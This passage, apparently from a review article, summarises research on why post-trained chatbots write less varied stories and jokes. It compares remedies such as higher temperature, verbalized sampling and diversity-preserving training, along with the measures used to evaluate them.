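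When Lanchantin and colleagues had a model invent people at a higher temperature, quality fell sharply. Yun and colleagues found that chatbots using the standard chat format still gave similar answers at high temperatures. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) cites Tevet and Berant's finding that changing sampling settings can alter a text's form without changing its meaning much. A slightly higher temperature may still give a writer some fresh phrasing, but it is unlikely to produce new ideas.

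### Asking for several answers with probabilities

A user can also change the request, for example by asking for five coffee jokes and the probability of each instead of one joke, as *Verbalized Sampling* proposes. In the paper's example, the chatbot stopped repeating the police-report joke and gave five different ones, including the depresso pun, with a stated probability of 0.10, and the one about cold brew taking a gap year, with 0.07.

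According to the paper, this works because different requests have different most likely responses. A chatbot that always gives the most likely response to a request for a joke will always tell the same one. But the most likely list of five jokes contains five different jokes, because a list that repeats one joke is a poor list. If the request also asks for each joke's probability, the most likely response should resemble the range of jokes that the base model learned.

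The chatbot writes the stated probabilities as part of its text, and they needn't match how often it would tell each joke. The five in the example add up to 0.62. A user can still ask for answers with probabilities below a certain level to get less common ones.

The researchers tested this method on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, comparing equal numbers of answers for each type of request. In creative writing, diversity was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with direct requests, and human ratings rose by 25.7 per cent. The method recovered 66.8 per cent of the base model's diversity. More capable models gained more, and the paper reports no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

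Quality falls if the user asks for too many answers at once, so ten requests for five jokes work better than one request for fifty. Someone who wants only one joke gets four extra and has to choose. If everyone picks the joke with the highest stated probability, they may all end up with the same one again.

### Has the variety gone, or is it hidden?

These results seem to contradict Karouzos and colleagues, who conclude that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning by changing how a trained model is used. But the two studies measured different things. Karouzos and colleagues asked Olmo 3 for one answer at a time, not for several answers together or for probabilities, and the only change they tested at inference time was switching off its reasoning. Their conclusion therefore goes further than their experiment supports.

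Training can make a chatbot answer every direct request for a joke with the same one, even though it can still produce others. The experiment on Olmo 3 shows that its direct answers have narrowed, and verbalized sampling shows that other chatbots can still produce much of what their direct answers now leave out. To compare these findings in one model, researchers could use the verbalized sampling prompt on Olmo 3 before and after each training stage.

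Prompting alone hasn't restored all the lost variety, which gives good support to a weaker version of the claim by Karouzos and colleagues. Even by its developers' figures, verbalized sampling leaves about a third of the base model's diversity unrecovered. Springer and colleagues similarly asked Llama and Qwen chatbots for several deliberately different stories in one response. This increased semantic diversity, but the chatbots were still less varied than their base models. Larger chatbots were also usually still less varied than smaller ones, even though larger base models were more varied.

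*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which several models took turns writing stories. Each model saw all the earlier stories, including those by other models, and was told to write one as different as possible. The stories became somewhat less alike, but they were still much more similar to one another than to stories by people. Evidently, the models could avoid repeating particular details while still writing a recognisable kind of story.

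### What the measures miss

Several of these methods perform best on the quantities they were designed to increase. Each version of CrPO did best on the score used to weight its training, and DivPO's keyword models learned to use rarer words and then scored well on the number of different words. These results show that the training worked as intended, but they are weaker evidence that a reader would find the stories more varied.

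The choice of diversity measure can determine whether preference training appears to help or hurt. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula and colleagues counted only good answers. Preference-trained models scored higher on diversity by this measure because they gave more good answers overall, although their wording and sentence structure were less varied.

Other measures compare stories by their narrative rather than their wording. Sahu and colleagues have an AI judge reduce each story to a diagram of its characters, places and events, then estimate how many changes would turn one diagram into another. Replacing a baker with a pilot doesn't change the diagram if the same things happen to both. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* describes StoryScope, a method that codes stories on 304 narrative features.

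*Narrative Flattening* (2026) examines how post-training compresses themes, emotion and style in fiction. It also shows that human writing doesn't set a single standard. Passages of conflict, surprise or curiosity made up about 41 per cent of *New Yorker* stories but only 23 to 26 per cent of stories in two other collections, so a chatbot could match the range of one collection and still seem narrow compared with another.

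*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), challenges the remedies most directly. It examines the emotional arc (how a story's mood rises and falls) and the type of opening in creative writing. Both became less varied even when the models were trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. For example, sixteen stories might have different characters, settings and vocabulary, yet all begin with a description of the morning and move from loneliness to hope. Counting different words would miss this similarity, and comparing embeddings could easily miss it too.

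The paper's preliminary diagnosis is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the reward. This would explain why choosing rarer responses from among the high-scoring ones doesn't solve the problem. If a reward model favours hopeful endings, most of the stories that DivPO accepts as good will have one, and picking the rarest of them may change only the characters and the wording.
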